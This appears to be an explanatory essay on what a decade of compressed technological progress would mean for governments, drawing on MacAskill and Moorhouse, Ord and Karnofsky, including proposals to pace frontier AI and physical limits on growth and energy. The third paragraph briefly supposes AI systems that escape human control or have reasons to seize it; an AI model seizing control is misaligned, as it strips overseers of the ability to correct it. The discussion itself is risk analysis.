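For a government, seventy years of progress in a decade would be nearly as hard to handle as a hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into the ten years after 1925. People would land on the Moon in 1929, the Second World War would last about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over the missile crisis, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

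If technology advanced ten times faster, people would still read, argue and learn at their usual speed. If their thinking sped up tenfold too, history would take the same course, only faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to a century in which technology changes as it actually did, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections would still come at fixed intervals, and societies that learn from their mistakes over a lifetime would have no time to do so.

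Many problems would arise within the same few years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, AI systems that people can't control, and robot armies that would obey a dictator without question. Governments would also have to decide who owns resources in space and whether AI systems have rights. Solving one problem can make another worse. Combining countries' AI development in a single project would give developers less reason to cut corners on safety, but it would also give whoever ran the project much more power. Giving AI systems rights might reduce their reasons to seize control, but it could also rule out some ways of controlling them.

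Rivals would also have less time to respond to each other. Suppose two economies follow the same path, one a year behind the other. The leader is 3.5% bigger if output doubles every twenty years, 41% bigger if it doubles every two years, and four times as big if it doubles every six months. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want countries to agree to share power before anyone knows who will be ahead. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them, but a country that has already won gains little by sharing.

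### Could institutions speed up too?

Governments have moved much faster in emergencies. In 1941 the US Congress took about two months to pass the Lend-Lease Act, which let the United States supply countries fighting Germany. American regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome. The mumps vaccine, usually considered the fastest before that, took about four years.

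MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Covid vaccine as an example of delay. The US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting almost a month after the manufacturers announced their trial results, possibly because it had to give 15 days' public notice. A month is a significant part of the total when everything else takes less than a year.

Emergency speed is also hard to keep up. In 2020 governments put other work aside to deal with one disease. They couldn't do that for ten years if nearly every field were moving at that pace. Fast decisions can take a long time to correct. Less than eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, President Roosevelt authorised the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Congress didn't apologise until 1988, 46 years later. That delay spans a little over two doublings at the twenty-year pace and 23 at the two-year pace.

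AI could also help people make decisions by checking claims, forecasting the effects of policies and finding agreements that people would miss. Two countries might let AI negotiators compare their secrets, if the negotiators then deleted everything except the final deal. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least a couple of months. But in 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work often couldn't use the best models. Politicians may also ignore good advice they dislike, and some dangers might come before AI is good enough to help with them.

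How much AI could speed up a law depends on the steps it can't shorten. If drafting and analysis take four of the five years, and hearings, votes and notice periods take the fifth, AI that makes drafting and analysis ten times as fast cuts the total to 1.4 years. With a two-year doubling time, that is still 0.7 of a doubling, nearly three times as much as passes during an unassisted law at today's pace. AI would therefore make up for most of the faster pace, but only if legislators trusted it with drafting and analysis.

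A third objection is that new technology may take much longer to change daily life than to invent. American factories got only about half their mechanical power from electricity around 1920, about forty years after the first power stations opened. A century of progress could also consist largely of mathematics and software that most people never see. This is a good reason to expect living standards to rise more slowly than technology advances, but it is less reassuring about weapons, because a new pathogen is dangerous as soon as one group can make it.

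### A faster pace without acceleration

None of these problems requires growth to keep accelerating. At the end of *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord considers AI that makes AI research ten times as fast and changes nothing else. If AI capability would have been A(t) after t years of purely human research, it would instead be A(10t), so each year would bring a decade of progress while the curve kept its shape.

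At that speed, algorithmic efficiency would double every 24 days instead of every eight months. A three-month safety review, which now spans less than half a doubling, would span nearly four. A company three months behind the leader would trail by as much progress as a company two and a half years behind does today. Ord worries that such gaps would make it more likely that one company wins everything. Each new model could also be a much larger jump from the last, so society would have fewer chances to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems.

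The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI can be read as attempts to lengthen this doubling time. Ord lists monthly limits on capability gains and compulsory pauses at set levels. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress.

A monthly limit sets the doubling time directly, while the effect of a pause depends on how fast progress already is. A three-month pause after every doubling would lengthen an eight-month doubling time to 11 months and a one-month doubling time to four months. If companies kept buying chips during the pause, they could make up some of the lost time afterwards.

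MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest the opposite approach of speeding up algorithmic research now. Less room for improvement would then remain when AI takes over the research, so the fastest period would be shorter. This would be risky because it would also leave less time to prepare before that period starts.

### How long fast doubling could last

Twenty doublings multiply output about a million times, and are more than Hanson found in any earlier growth mode. They would take 400 years at a twenty-year doubling time, 40 years at a two-year one, and 40 weeks at a two-week one. Hanson made the two-year calculation in 2000, in a passage that Holden Karnofsky quotes on Cold Takes. Two years was a slow case for Hanson, because the growth modes he studied suggested that output might soon double every two weeks or less. He thought that even faster modes might follow, but that growth would then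 reach fundamental limits within a few decades at most.

Karnofsky argues in *This Can't Go On* that even today's growth can't last long by historical standards. He assumes growth of 2% a year, which doubles the economy every 35 years. After 8,200 years, or about 234 doublings, the economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. There are probably fewer than 10^70 atoms in our galaxy, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. The galaxy is also much too big to cross in that time. If output doubled every year, it would reach the same size in less than 250 years, and if it doubled every month, in less than 20.

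These figures barely change if the estimate of available matter is wrong. Even at the speed of light, people could travel only 250 light years in 250 years, and roughly a millionth of the galaxy's stars are that close. A factor of a million is only about twenty doublings, so yearly doubling would reach the limit about twenty years earlier.

Output measures value rather than quantity, though, and a better medicine may contain no more atoms than a worse one. There are also vastly more ways to arrange atoms than there are atoms. This makes the limit less strict, but another 1,200 years of 2% growth would multiply output by a further 20 billion, all of it from higher quality. Karnofsky can imagine such an economy but doesn't expect one. He expects growth either to slow, to explode and then hit its limits, or to end in a collapse.

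### Limits on computing and energy

AI has much nearer limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before power supply and other constraints stopped them. Those 13 doublings would take about six years at the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year. Software may have more room to improve. By one rough measure, language models need about 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a person does by adulthood. Closing that gap would take 17 doublings of efficiency. That would take 11 years if each doubling took eight months, or 17 months if each took one month. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the ultimate limit is probably far beyond the human brain.

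The Landauer limit, the least energy that can erase one bit of information, limits how energy-efficient chips can become. A reader commenting on *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* put chips about three orders of magnitude, or ten doublings, away from this limit, but gave no calculation. The number of doublings left depends on how many bits a chip has to erase per operation. At room temperature, one joule could erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits, and Nvidia's H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. Efficiency could therefore double about 15 more times if each operation had to erase 10,000 bits, or about 25 more times if it had to erase ten. Chips would need more than the minimum energy to work reliably, so they would probably stop short of this limit.

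AI could also stop improving long before reaching any of these limits. Ord mentions that training data may lack information on many subjects, and that even the best possible neural network may be far worse than a different design nobody has found.

For the economy as a whole, energy is easier to measure than value. MacAskill and Moorhouse put human energy use at about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Karnofsky cites a calculation that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the Sun's total output in 1,400 years and that of the galaxy's stars in 2,500. The table converts these figures into doublings.

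| Energy use equal to | Doublings from today | Time at 20 years each | Time at 2 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 7 | 130 years | 13 years |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 13 | 270 years | 27 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 46 | 920 years | 92 years |
| The output of all the stars in the galaxy | 82 | 1,640 years | 164 years |

Output could double more often than this, since it has grown faster than energy use for decades. But heat could become a problem on Earth well before energy runs out. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight falling on Earth, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. Energy use would reach that level after about 12 doublings, or about 25 years if each doubling took two years. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would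 have warmed the Earth anyway.

The last row of the table is impossible at either pace, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. Once people and machines used all of the Sun's energy, further growth would depend on reaching other stars. Ord calls this growth "slow and cubic", because the volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance travelled. A civilisation expanding at a constant speed would double that volume each time it got about 26% farther from its starting point. A century after setting out, the next doubling would take about 26 years, and after a thousand years, about 260.
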